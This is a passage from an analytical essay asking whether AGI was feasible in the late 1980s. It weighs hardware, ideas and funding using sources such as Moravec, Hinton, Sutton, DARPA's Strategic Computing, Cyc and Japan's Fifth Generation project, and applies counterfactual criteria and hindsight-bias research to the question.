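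His forecasts have a mixed record. In the 1970s he expected that a million dollars would buy human-equivalent hardware in about ten years. According to his later price data, a million dollars' worth of the best-value computers of 1988 had about 1,800 MIPS, a few hundred times less than he had forecast. In 1998 he expected cheap machines to have human-equivalent hardware in the 2020s, while many long-time AI researchers were talking about centuries. His forecast now looks far better than theirs, but, like Kurzweil's date, it can't show that hardware was the reason.

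### Hinton's diagnosis and Sutton's lesson

Geoffrey Hinton helped make backpropagation popular in 1986, but it then went out of fashion. The usual explanation was that it couldn't make good use of networks with many layers. *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, says instead that computers were "thousands of times too slow", labelled datasets were "hundreds of times too small", and deep networks were too small and started from badly chosen connection strengths. University of Waterloo lecture notes attribute even larger estimates to Hinton, with datasets thousands of times too small and computers millions of times too slow. These figures are best read as rough impressions, because the shortfall depends on the task and the machine.

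In his lecture for the 2018 Turing Award, Hinton said that "the deciding factor I think was the increase in compute power". In 2009 two of his students trained a network on graphics processors to recognise the sounds of speech, and it did slightly better than systems that had taken thirty years to develop. In 2012 two other students entered an image-recognition contest and got an error rate of 16%, when the standard systems were stuck at about 25%.

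Hinton isn't neutral, since he had defended the method for decades and his diagnosis puts the blame elsewhere. But the method worked once people scaled it up, which is good evidence that lack of scale had been a large part of the problem. His account also includes some new ideas. Between 2005 and 2009 researchers found better ways to set the starting connection strengths, made networks more robust by switching off units at random during training, and adopted the rectified linear unit. This unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, which takes less calculation than the S-shaped curve that earlier networks used. Someone could have proposed it in 1986 despite the weaker computers, although it may have taken large networks to show that it was useful.

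Hinton's numbers raise the same question about access as Moravec's. In the *Geoffrey Hinton interview* for a DeepLearning.AI course, he recalls that his machine in 1986 ran at less than 100,000 FLOP/s, and that people had about ten million by 1993. A machine thousands of times faster than the 1993 one would do tens of billions. By Moravec's account, the largest supercomputers of 1998 already did trillions of operations per second. So the computing that Hinton lacked for speech and pictures existed in the 1990s, but in places where he couldn't use it. The labelled data mostly did not exist anywhere. Neither shortfall shows how much computing or data an AGI would have needed.

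In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), argues more broadly from seventy years of AI research that general methods able to use more and more computation win in the end, by a large margin. In chess, deep search beat programs built on human understanding of the game, and the same happened in Go twenty years later. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military research agency, statistical programs that did much more calculation beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Vision researchers eventually replaced their hand-designed edge and shape detectors with neural networks.

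Sutton explains why researchers kept making the same mistake. Computers barely get faster during a single project, so the only way to improve the results is to build in human knowledge. This helps at first but later stops helping, while search and learning keep improving as machines get faster.

If Sutton is right, people in the 1980s could not have made up for slow hardware by writing down enough rules, because that approach levels off before it reaches general intelligence. They would have needed search and learning, the methods that use the most computation. This counts against the late-1980s claim. However, Sutton is comparing methods as computers get faster, and his examples don't show how little computation the best possible learning method would need. He also says that progress came when massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use", so it depended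 on finding the right methods as well as on faster hardware.

### Do ideas and data follow from compute?

The most ambitious version of the hardware view appears in MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (May 2026), which Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson based on a talk by Neil Thompson. It attributes AI progress to ideas, data, hardware efficiency (how much calculation a unit of money buys) and spending, and argues that hardware efficiency was the bottleneck for about seventy years.

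Brown and Fogelson begin by pointing out that the ideas are old. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that statistics could predict the next piece of an English text from the words before it, as language models now do. He also proposed a way to measure how good such predictions are. Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, a simple artificial neuron that learns, in 1957, and was discussing networks with several layers by 1962. Brown and Fogelson admit that some key algorithms were still missing.

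They respond that algorithms and data are "downstream of compute". With faster machines, researchers would have had impressive results earlier. Those results would have shown which directions deserved work, rewarded methods that use a lot of calculation, and attracted people and money, so the missing algorithms would have been found sooner. Data depended on hardware too, since the text on the internet exists only because hundreds of millions of people could afford computers. Even scanning the world's libraries requires software that reads print, and Moravec's history suggests that good software of that kind had to wait for 10-MIPS machines. They don't think early researchers could have solved the problem by spending more either, since by their estimate a present-day model would have cost many times the world's annual output on the hardware of 1946.

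The claim about data seems right, at least for text on today's scale. The claim about algorithms depends more on the history, and for that Brown and Fogelson cite a paper from the time. Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, wrote that "speed limitations" kept neural networks relatively small. Brown and Fogelson end the quotation there, but the original sentence adds that small networks had nevertheless handled some surprisingly difficult problems. The next sentence mentions networks of fewer than 150 units that could detect undersea mines or generate speech.

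Bernard Widrow's own career also fits the argument poorly. His group at Stanford built some of the first learning networks around 1960, tried and failed to find a rule for training several layers, and then moved to signal processing for twenty years. Nothing in their account suggests that a faster computer would have helped them find the rule. In the same article, Widrow and Lehr expected fairly cheap machines to match the brain's processing soon, but warned that such power would do little good "unless we can utilize it effectively".

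An early idea can be far from a working method, as the mathematics of the units that Widrow and Rosenblatt studied shows. A single unit multiplies each input by an adjustable number, adds the results and outputs +1 or −1 depending on whether the total passes a threshold. With two inputs, this amounts to drawing a straight line across a square and outputting +1 on one side and −1 on the other. The unit cannot output +1 whenever the two inputs are equal and −1 whenever they differ, because the equal cases sit at opposite corners of the square, as do the unequal ones, and no straight line separates the two pairs. A faster computer would not help. In the terms of the condition for AGI, R has no finite value if K contains only this unit. More layers solve the problem, but only if someone knows how to train them.

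People at the time could not easily see which early ideas would matter, either. The journalist Robert Wright, who interviewed Hinton in 1983, concludes in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983* (2026) that the power of today's language models was implicit in Hinton's approach "but only in a vague way". He isn't sure that even Hinton saw the whole picture. FutureTech can fairly reply that results from bigger machines would have made it clearer which ideas mattered. That seems likely for Hinton's networks after 1986, when the training method was available and people could have scaled it up, but the reply is much less convincing for Widrow's group in the 1960s.

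Hinton's Turing lecture gives an example of how one idea can greatly reduce the computation needed. The obvious way to train a network, which Turing and others had proposed in some form, is to change one connection slightly and keep the change if the network does better. This works, but every connection has to be tested separately. Backpropagation calculates the effect of changing every connection in one pass forward through the network and one pass back. Hinton says this is about a million times faster for a network with a million connections. Moravec thought the computers of 1976 were too slow by the same factor. Anyone who knew only the older method would have wrongly concluded that such a network had to wait for a computer a million times faster.

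## The view that too little money and effort were spent

Some people think AGI is late mainly because hardly anyone tried to build it. Governments and companies spent a good deal on AI after 1956, but mostly on programs for particular tasks. Minsky estimated that at most 30 researchers were working full-time on human reasoning. At the $130,000 per researcher that Goertzel budgeted for a project of his own in 2010, 30 researchers would cost just under $4 million a year. One rich donor could have paid for ten times as many, though nobody knows what they would have found.

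Goertzel is the best-known defender of this view. Chace recounts a talk in which he said a decade of real effort would be enough to build AGI. Chace also compares funding AGI with rescuing the banks after 2008, which showed that the world economy can produce enormous sums when people feel the need. Goertzel's own requests were small. In 2010 he wanted about $25 million to fund 33 people for five years. He expected them to build an AGI "toddler", a program with roughly a small child's abilities that people could teach in a virtual world or a robot body.

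This price looks too low given Goertzel's history. Between 1998 and 2001 he had 45 researchers at his company Webmind working on an early version of the same design. If the team was that size throughout, it put in about 135 person-years, and the new project would have taken 165. Goertzel said the first attempt had taught him a lot, including what to avoid, and second attempts often go better. But the first attempt had taken most of the effort he was now asking for, and it hadn't produced a toddler-level AI.

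His view is also more mixed than the talk suggests. In his 2012 reply to Deutsch, he blamed weak hardware as well as limited funding, and added that it is hard to make many complicated components work together. Money can pay for more people to do that work, but it can make up for weak hardware only to the extent that bigger machines are for sale.

Moravec thought a human-equivalent machine needed 100 million MIPS, which by his figures would have cost roughly $56 billion at 1988 prices. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion in the prices of its time, or well over $56 billion in 1988 dollars. So in theory, a country willing to spend as much on AGI as the United States had spent on Apollo could have bought the raw computing speed.

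Buying tens of thousands of machines would have been a huge gamble, mainly because the buyers would have had no program to run on them. Nobody knew how to get that many machines to work efficiently on one problem either, and Moravec had struggled with a few thousand small processors. The estimate also leaves out training.

### Broken promises

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011), Goertzel and Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, partly explained why the money was missing. They called investment in AGI "noticeably weak" compared with investment in other kinds of science and technology, and said this was because premature claims by earlier AI researchers had made investors and funding agencies wary. They admitted that they were biased, but correctly expected the money to come eventually, in a boom like the one that built up the internet in the late 1990s.

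They also thought that progress in neighbouring fields, such as computer hardware, programming languages and neuroscience, was steadily reducing the effort needed to build an AGI. This makes the claim about money harder to defend for earlier decades. If $25 million would have been enough in 2010, the same project would have cost more in 1985, perhaps far more.

The clearest case of lost confidence comes from Britain. In the early 1970s the Science Research Council was getting more and more applications for AI grants, and its chairman asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973) prints his survey with other scientists' comments. He divided the field into advanced automation, computer studies of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between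 them that was mostly robot building. He thought the first two had clear aims and had made some respectable progress. He found the bridge work even more disappointing than the rest and doubted that anyone had given good reasons for doing it, but he also thought that AI was not a single field without it.

Before the report came out, researchers in Edinburgh had been pressing for a DEC10, or PDP-10, the computer that most American AI researchers used. British researchers were therefore short even of the machine that Moravec found hopelessly slow. An overview published with the report describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and the council itself, which lasted almost a decade. A major new programme came only after a review in 1982.

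The loss of confidence clearly set back AI in Britain. But it can't explain why nobody built an AGI elsewhere, because American laboratories kept working through the same years with better machines. Lighthill was also reacting to poor results, so slow progress partly caused the shortage of money.

### What could anyone have shown a funder?

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight describes how results and money depend on each other. Dynomight estimates that the most powerful computer in the world in 2005 could have trained a model like GPT-2 in about six weeks, and asks why nobody did this. The obvious answers are that nobody had invented the methods and that the laboratory with the computer cared about nuclear weapons instead. Dynomight accepts both answers, but asks why nobody had invented the methods or was building such computers for language.

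Language models existed twenty years ago but weren't very good. As computing got cheaper, researchers could run more experiments with methods that needed a lot of it. Some of the experiments gave promising results, which drew more people into the subject. Their ideas improved performance, which attracted still more researchers and more money for computing. Cheaper computing therefore sped up this feedback loop as well as reducing the cost of each experiment.

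The Moon landing was different because when the United States committed itself in 1961, engineers already knew the physics of getting a spacecraft there and the conditions a crew needed to survive. Everyone could also see what success would look like. In 2000, researchers didn't know how to make language models much better, what it would cost, how long it would take or how good the resulting models would be. They could only proceed step by step, and no sensible government would have committed an Apollo-sized budget to such work.

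Dynomight also suggests a thought experiment in which civilization collapses and, a thousand years later, people rebuild the technology of 2005. They remember nothing about language models except that 10^21 FLOP of training on a huge amount of text produces something useful. Dynomight thinks they would probably build a language model sooner than we did. They would know hardly any of the method, so their advantage would mostly be knowing that the effort will succeed.

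If this is right, the lack of money could have caused a real delay even though the funders behaved sensibly. Anyone who complains that nobody paid for AGI in 1985 also has to say what a researcher could have shown a funder then to justify the expense. Goertzel had this problem himself. He had spoken to people who respected his project and could easily have afforded it, but they wanted confidence that it would work, and a local university expert would probably have told them that human-level AI was centuries away. He concluded that he needed a demonstration as startling as Sputnik, which he didn't have the money to produce.

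But a funder who pays without waiting for evidence can start the loop early. A grant for time on a fast machine helps researchers' experiments in much the same way as a fall in the price of computing. Several funders took that kind of risk in the 1980s.

### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

Japan's trade and industry ministry ran the Fifth Generation project for eleven years, from 1982 to 1992. The project aimed to develop new computer technology for handling knowledge, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, reports that it cost ¥54.15 billion ($416.54 million) and that about 100 young engineers worked on it. The average cost was about $38 million a year.

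The engineers based their machines on logic programming, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. Given a list of everyone's parents and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can find anybody's grandparents. Such a program may have to try many combinations of rules, so the project built five models of parallel computer, one with 512 processors, that could draw many conclusions at once.

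These machines worked, and the IPSJ Computer Museum calls the system the fastest and largest in the world for that kind of processing. But they didn't make computers generally intelligent, and they had little commercial success. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that the project was basic research for the international community and that Japan never meant it to make its industry more competitive. They date its completion to March 1995. An outside evaluation by Treleaven, *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, is favourable, but Treleaven considers the way Japan drew up the plan the most valuable part.

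The Fifth Generation project shows that a well-funded team could make logical inference much faster without solving the problem of common sense, since people still had to think of the rules the computer applied. It would be unfair to call the project a failed attempt at AGI, because human-level intelligence was not its official goal.

The American response was much bigger. DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993 in a program called Strategic Computing. The historians Roland and Shiman (2002) wrote its history in *Strategic Computing*. DARPA commissioned their study but withdrew its funding before they had finished, so the book is not an official account.

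The planners were aiming at something like human intelligence. According to Roland and Shiman, they imagined machines that would run ten billion instructions per second and match people at seeing, hearing, speaking and thinking. The planners meant to advance a set of technologies together. Better chips would go into new parallel computers, which would run new AI software. The military would then use the software in a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle management system.

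The hardware came close to the plan. By 1988 the second version of the Connection Machine sustained 2 to 10 billion FLOP/s on large problems. Speech recognition also did well, and in 1987 a system at Carnegie Mellon could recognize a vocabulary of 1,000 words with 95% accuracy, though it took about ten times as long as the speech itself. But the expert-system teams never managed to combine their reasoning techniques into one general-purpose program, and the vision teams found no method that reliably turned camera data into a coherent picture of a scene. DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant. A program for planning military transport did so well in the 1991 Gulf War that some people said it had repaid everything the programme spent on AI.

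People who blame missing ideas can point out that the computers reached roughly the planned speed and still didn't think. Those who blame hardware can answer that the planned speed was far too low, since ten billion instructions per second (10,000 MIPS) is a ten-thousandth of Moravec's figure for human performance.

Supporters of the money view can point out that AI itself received only a modest part of the billion. The responsible DARPA office spent $47 million on AI and robotics in 1987, a figure that includes its ordinary research budget. Expert systems, which were supposed to supply the reasoning, got $3.6 million in 1986 and $5.2 million in 1988. The programme was also badly run. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on it, none of which lasted long, and general budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 further disrupted its plans.

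Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over the office in 1987, cut spending on AI and robotics to less than $31 million by 1989. He thought AI was possible in principle, but that computers were too slow for the known methods and, more importantly, that the methods failed on larger problems. "If you don't have the idea," he told the historians, "you can't create it by a crash program." He compared the search for AI to rowing to the Moon, which is impossible however many rowers there are and however hard they are beaten. Robert Simpson, who managed AI research at DARPA, argued that the price of a single bomber would pay for a decade of AI research. Some of the money for basic AI research came back in 1991, but by then DARPA had largely dropped machine intelligence as the programme's goal and turned to faster general-purpose computers.

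Like Dynomight, Roland and Shiman compare Strategic Computing with Apollo. They argue that a planner can organize a project as complicated as the Apollo spacecraft if all the components are available or within reach, because engineers can then fix whatever falls behind by spending more on it. In Strategic Computing, people still had to invent the components, and Roland and Shiman find it hard to see how any plan could have succeeded. This seems right for the programme as DARPA designed it, but researchers might have found more of the ideas in a more patient programme with no deadlines for vehicles and cockpits.

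### Cyc

Douglas Lenat's Cyc project was that kind of patient effort. It began in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium that American companies had formed partly in response to Japan. Lenat thought programs were brittle because they lacked the everyday knowledge people never bother to write down, for example that someone who has died stays dead, or that a full cup spills if you turn it over. His team set out to enter this knowledge by hand, in a form of logic that a computer could reason with. They planned to do this for about ten years, until the program had enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading.

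In 1995 Lenat reported that Cyc had taken about 100 person-years of work. His staff had written roughly a million common-sense statements, covering about 100,000 concepts. They continued the work at a separate company, Cycorp, and were still adding to Cyc when Lenat died in 2023. Customers used it for practical purposes, but it never became able to teach itself by reading ordinary books, and nobody regards it as an AGI.

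Cyc's budget is harder to establish than those of the government programmes because private companies paid for much of the early work. At Goertzel's $130,000 a year, a hundred person-years of work cost $13 million, which would make Cyc cheap compared with the other two. Giving Lenat a thousand people, as a supporter of the money view might suggest, probably wouldn't have helped much. As with McCarthy's rowboat, a team ten times as large would have produced a longer list that was still incomplete. Cyc had an unusually direct plan for common sense, the same leader for almost forty years and computers that became many thousands of times faster. Its failure is therefore better evidence against its method than Strategic Computing's failure is against any of the methods DARPA funded.

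### The money that neural networks didn't get

These projects spent most of their AI money on systems in which people wrote the rules. Most experts favoured this approach at the time. The results show that hundreds of millions of dollars were not enough to make it work, but they are much weaker evidence of what the same money would have achieved with neural networks, which later succeeded.

Neural networks had some support in the 1980s. According to Defense Media Network, the first computers able to run them appeared that decade but could handle only small networks, and training them took almost as much work as writing rules because people had to label every example. While Schwartz was cutting funding for expert systems, he began to fund research on models based on the nervous system. But the sums were small, and the field had been out of favour for years, partly because of a still-disputed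 book by Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert.

In October 1987 DARPA started a five-month review of neural networks, directed by Bernard Widrow. Its report, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989), gives a good idea of what the field could have shown a funder. The reviewers heard about 77 attempts to apply neural networks, only four of which had led to systems in use. One judged loan applications as well as the best human loan officer, one monitored a light bulb production line, and one recognized 100 spoken words. The fourth, a single artificial neuron that kept voice signals stable, was in nearly every long-distance telephone system.

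According to the study, a lack of funding was partly to blame. All four systems ran on personal computers, and the known applications needed much less speed and memory than existing machines could supply. The reviewers thought even modest funding would soon close this gap. This is about the best evidence from the period for the view that too little money was spent, since it shows that researchers weren't yet using the hardware already available.

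But the study also describes a second gap, which it calls much greater and more difficult. The best hardware of 1988 could not run a network with anything near the storage and speed of a bee's nervous system. The reviewers warned that without better machines the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness". Many of them worked on neural networks and stood to gain from a new programme, so it is more telling that they didn't present money for researchers as the whole answer.

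The study suggested spending more than $400 million over eight years, according to The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that in November 1988 the Pentagon announced $33 million over 17 months and said it would review the results before deciding whether to spend more. That is about $23 million a year, less than half of the more than $50 million a year the study suggested.

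The full $400 million might have made a real difference. It could have paid people to label pictures and recordings, and given researchers like Hinton time on the supercomputers that they couldn't otherwise use. Lack of access was part of what held his methods back, so the breakthroughs in speech and image recognition of 2009 and 2012 could plausibly have come some years earlier, and the feedback loop would have started sooner. But even spending the whole sum on computers at 1988 prices would have bought only about 720,000 MIPS, less than 1% of what Moravec thought a human-level machine needed.

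## How to judge a claim about an invention that was never made

The suggestion that $400 million might have brought the breakthroughs of 2009 and 2012 forward is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if some fact had been different. Nobody can rerun the 1980s to check it, so some historians think such statements are a waste of time. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, argues that they differ from ordinary historical claims only in degree. Anyone who says that a loss of confidence set back AI in Britain implies that British AI would otherwise have got further.

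Evidence can also bear quite directly on a counterfactual. After the arrest of Aldrich Ames, who had spied for the Soviet Union inside the CIA, the agency asked a team of specialists how it might have caught him earlier. They considered which security procedures would have exposed him, and could answer fairly precisely because they knew so much about his habits. We can test claims about a different 1988 in a similar way. Any such claim depends on a general rule, such as that vision programs improve when computers get faster, and we can check whether the rule holds in cases we can observe.

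### Six criteria

In 1996 Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for telling good counterfactuals about world politics from bad ones. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, quotes and criticises all six. The criteria also apply fairly well to technology.

A counterfactual claim should first be clear, which means it has an "if" and a "then" and changes one cause at a time. "AGI was possible in 1988" has no "if". The speaker might be supposing that DARPA fully funded neural networks, that every AI laboratory owned a Cray-2, or that somebody published a particular idea in 1975, and each of these would have different consequences. The consequences also depend on how the change comes about. Virmajoki ate oatmeal one morning and asks what he would have eaten if there had been none. If his children had finished it, he would have had bread,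 but if nobody had gone shopping, there would have been no bread either. Similarly, a laboratory that gets a Cray-2 because Congress doubled its budget also gets whatever else it buys with the money, while a laboratory that borrows one from the weather service gets only the machine.

The assumptions that connect the "if" to the "then" must also be compatible with each other and with the "if". Tetlock and Belkin call this requirement cotenability. Their example is an argument by the economic historian Robert Fogel that the American economy of the 19th century would have grown only slightly more slowly without railroads, partly because people would have invented the internal combustion engine sooner. Jon Elster objected that a theory of invention that predicts American cars fifty years early should also predict American railroads, contrary to Fogel's premise.

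The discovery claim can fail in the same way. Suppose someone says that serious funding in 1980 would have produced the missing ideas, because ideas come when the rewards are large enough. An AGI would have been worth a fortune in 1960 too, so by that theory people should have had the ideas before 1980.

Virmajoki thinks this criterion is too strict. If a colony of bacteria doubles every hour and has reached 4,000, we can still suppose that it had reached 8,000 instead and say that the next count would be 16,000, even though its growth rate rules out 8,000 at that point. He seems right, but his argument only helps someone who supposes that the idea already existed. Someone who says that people would have found the idea still needs a successful theory of invention.

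Two further criteria, theoretical and statistical consistency, require the connecting assumptions to agree with well-established theories and statistics. Computer science has a few firm results, such as the minimum number of comparisons needed to sort a list, that rule out some stories about what a clever program could have done. But there is no accepted theory of how much calculation intelligence takes. Lebow doubts that history or political science has any generally accepted theories either, and asks only that people state the assumptions they are using. Relevant statistics are also scarce, because nobody can work out a success rate from one invention.

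Projectability means that the connecting assumptions have consequences that people can check in new cases. For example, if the right program would have made a small computer intelligent, people should be able to get the same abilities out of smaller and smaller machines as knowledge grows, and we can look for that today. Virmajoki warns that a prediction may fail because a side assumption is wrong. If a modern method does badly on a 1988-sized computer, the computer may be too small, or the method may suit small computers poorly.

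The remaining criterion, historical consistency, requires a counterfactual to change as few well-established facts as possible. A story in which Napoleon has missiles breaks this rule. Lebow separates "plausible" counterfactuals, such as one in which Archduke Franz Ferdinand's car keeps to its planned route through Sarajevo, from "miracle" counterfactuals, such as a Cold War in which nobody can build nuclear weapons. He thinks both are useful for different purposes.

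The running claim is a miracle counterfactual, since someone has to hand over a program from an unspecified future. That is fine if we only want to know what the machines could do. The discovery and money claims are about how history could have gone, so they and everything they assume have to be plausible. Lebow's example is the argument that public health measures could have saved many Europeans from the Black Death. This would have required people to know that human action affects the spread of disease, and someone to have the power to stop trade. An account of training a huge neural network in 1988 has a similar problem if it requires a weapons laboratory to lend its supercomputer for a year for work on a method with four working applications.

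Lebow also warns about multiplying probabilities. A story with five steps, each with a 50% chance, has about a 3% chance overall. AGI in 1988 might easily have required five: thinking of the design, finding a way to train it, gathering the data, getting the machine, and keeping the funder patient. Early successes would have made the later steps more likely, though, and there may have been several routes. With ten independent routes, each with a 3% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about one in four. But the routes would hardly have been independent, because they all needed a fast enough computer.

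### The nearest possible world

In *Counterfactuals* (1973), the philosopher David Lewis gave an influential account of what makes a counterfactual true. He proposed ranking all the ways the world could have been by how much they resemble ours. "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over" is true if kangaroos topple over in the worlds most like ours where they have no tails. Worlds in which they walk on crutches don't count, because those differ from ours more than the missing tails require.

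On Lewis's account, AGI *might* have arrived by 1990 if it arrives by then in at least some of the nearest possible worlds where the supposed condition holds. The claim that it *would* have arrived is stronger because it requires AGI to arrive in all of them.

In a later paper, Lewis explained that in a near world, history matches ours exactly until shortly before the change. Then something small and local goes differently, such as a few extra nerve cells firing in someone's brain, and everything afterwards follows the ordinary laws of nature. A single new idea fits this description well, since a slightly different train of thought could have led somebody to the rectified linear unit in 1986.

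No small event could have given the researchers of 1988 everything the field knows in 2026. Many thousands of people learned it over decades, mostly from experiments on computers that did not exist in 1988. Much of it is about what fails, or about which settings make a method work. Without an enormous miracle, people could have learned all this by 1988 only if they had had much faster computers much earlier, and then the claim would no longer be about the computers of 1988.

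A lot depends on how much later knowledge the claim assumes people had earlier. The small changes that are easiest to believe also achieve the least. The rectified linear unit would probably have helped Hinton in 1986, but his machine would have been just as slow and he would still have had very few labelled pictures. Fifty later ideas might have done far more, but getting them all early would have required fifty separate strokes of luck. Lewis accepted that similarity between worlds is vague, so people can reasonably disagree about close cases. But few would say that a world with the research library of 2026 in 1988 is closer to ours than a world with one extra formula.

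### Why "the bottleneck" can mean different things

Much of the argument between the ideas view and the hardware view is about the bottleneck, the input that would have sped up progress most if it had increased while the others stayed the same. The answer can depend on the exact question. As an invented example, suppose that a program's performance equals compute multiplied by ideas, and that each can rise from 1 to 10.

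| | Old ideas | New ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Old computers | 1 | 10 |
| New computers | 10 | 100 |

New computers alone add 9 points of performance, and so do new ideas alone, but together they add 99. A historian who adds the computers first will credit them with 9 points and the ideas with the other 90. One who adds the ideas first will do the reverse. The two historians agree on every fact in the table but disagree about whether computers or ideas mattered more.

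Averaging over both orders gives each input 49.5 points. That is a fair way to share credit, but it doesn't show what new ideas would have done on old computers. The table gives that result as 10.

In this example, the disagreement disappears if the historians measure gains as multiples, because each input multiplies performance by ten whichever comes first. The disagreement remains if performance equals the *smaller* of the two numbers. Raising either one alone then leaves performance at 1, so whichever is raised last seems to account for the whole gain. Neither input is the bottleneck by the usual definition, since increasing either one by itself has no effect. AGI in 1988 may have been in roughly this position.

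In a real example from the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano compared Fritz, which won the 1995 computer chess championship, with a modern program. Modern software could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computation Fritz used, while modern hardware could have cut the winner's spending on computing to far less than a thousandth. Hardware therefore seems to matter more for winning in 1995, but software seems to matter more for playing as well as programs did in 2015, because the old methods basically can't reach that level on any amount of hardware.

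The late-1980s claim also involves a goal far beyond what programs of the time could do, so we should expect ideas to look very important in it. Their apparent importance doesn't mean the old hardware was enough.

The answer also depends on whether we hold ideas fixed when we imagine faster machines, because faster machines help researchers find new ideas. Shulman noted in the same discussion that when compute and labour grow in step, we can't tell from their history alone which contributed more at the margin. Researchers have to separate their effects another way, such as by running old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones.

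### Hindsight

Anyone who judges 1980s AI research today knows which methods later succeeded. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper, reports tests of how knowing an outcome affects people's judgement.

He gave students at two Israeli universities 150-word accounts of events they probably didn't know, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account came with four possible outcomes. One group did not learn what had happened. The other four groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as true, so three of them got false information. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

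In one version, students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while students who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. False reports also raised estimates: students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave a Gurkha victory 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who didn't know the outcome. Fischhoff ran six versions with four different events, which allowed 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who thought an outcome had happened rated it as more likely than students who didn't know the outcome did, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

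Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account said that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the outcome but asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third, 94 students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered. The guessers who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points too high. Fischhoff called the effect "creeping determinism", but it is now better known as hindsight bias.

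Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two failures. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), 431 Brazilians showed no significant difference and only a small effect when the researchers pooled every comparison. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that researchers have found the bias in many kinds of experiments and real situations. The bias is probably real, but its size in short stories like these is uncertain.

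Patent research is closer to the subject, because patent officials and juries have to decide whether an invention was obvious at the time. In *Patently Non-Obvious*, Mandel (2006) found experimentally that hindsight distorts these decisions more than other legal judgements, and that warning jurors about it doesn't help. Tan (2022) studied accepted and rejected patent applications and found that evaluators are more likely to overrate obviousness when inventors move into less familiar areas of technology. Neural networks trained on huge amounts of text were unfamiliar in 1988, so people today may overrate how obvious they were then.

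The bias makes the 1986 backpropagation paper stand out, much as the officers' caution stood out to students who thought the British had won. But a sensible investor in 1988 could easily have chosen expert systems instead. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016) quotes a history according to which a single expert system was saving the computer maker DEC about $40 million a year by 1986, and the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by 1988. Neural network researchers could point to a bank's loan program and a light bulb factory.

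Hindsight can also mislead people who take the hardware view. Because we know that AI became powerful on enormous computers, we can easily assume it needed them. If someone had found a method in 1995 that needed little computing power, we would probably now think the computers of 1988 were more than powerful enough.

Warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, according to Fischhoff's retrospective, but helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might reduce it. Lebow and Tetlock tested a related remedy on foreign policy experts. Those who read about three points at which the Cuban missile crisis could have gone differently judged its outcome less inevitable than those who didn't, and the effect was larger when they also read arguments for each alternative. But Lebow admits that this kind of remedy uses one bias against another, because people overestimate the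 likelihood of whatever they can picture vividly. A detailed story about a laboratory that builds an AGI in 1988 will therefore seem more likely than it should.

### What insiders expected

Forecasts from the time are useful because people made them without knowing the outcome. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1967 Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation."

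The mathematician I. J. Good is a particularly useful case because he gave numbers and kept revising them. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, with a range of roughly 13 to 30, if people managed it within a century at all. In 1962 he put the date at 1978 and the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human in about 1994, plus or minus ten years. Over those eleven years, his predicted date moved about fifteen years later.

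Muehlhauser also found that people exaggerate how optimistic the field was. Simon is often quoted as predicting in 1960 that machines would, within twenty years, be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as promising average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky said the reporter had made it up. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Turing "Ronald".

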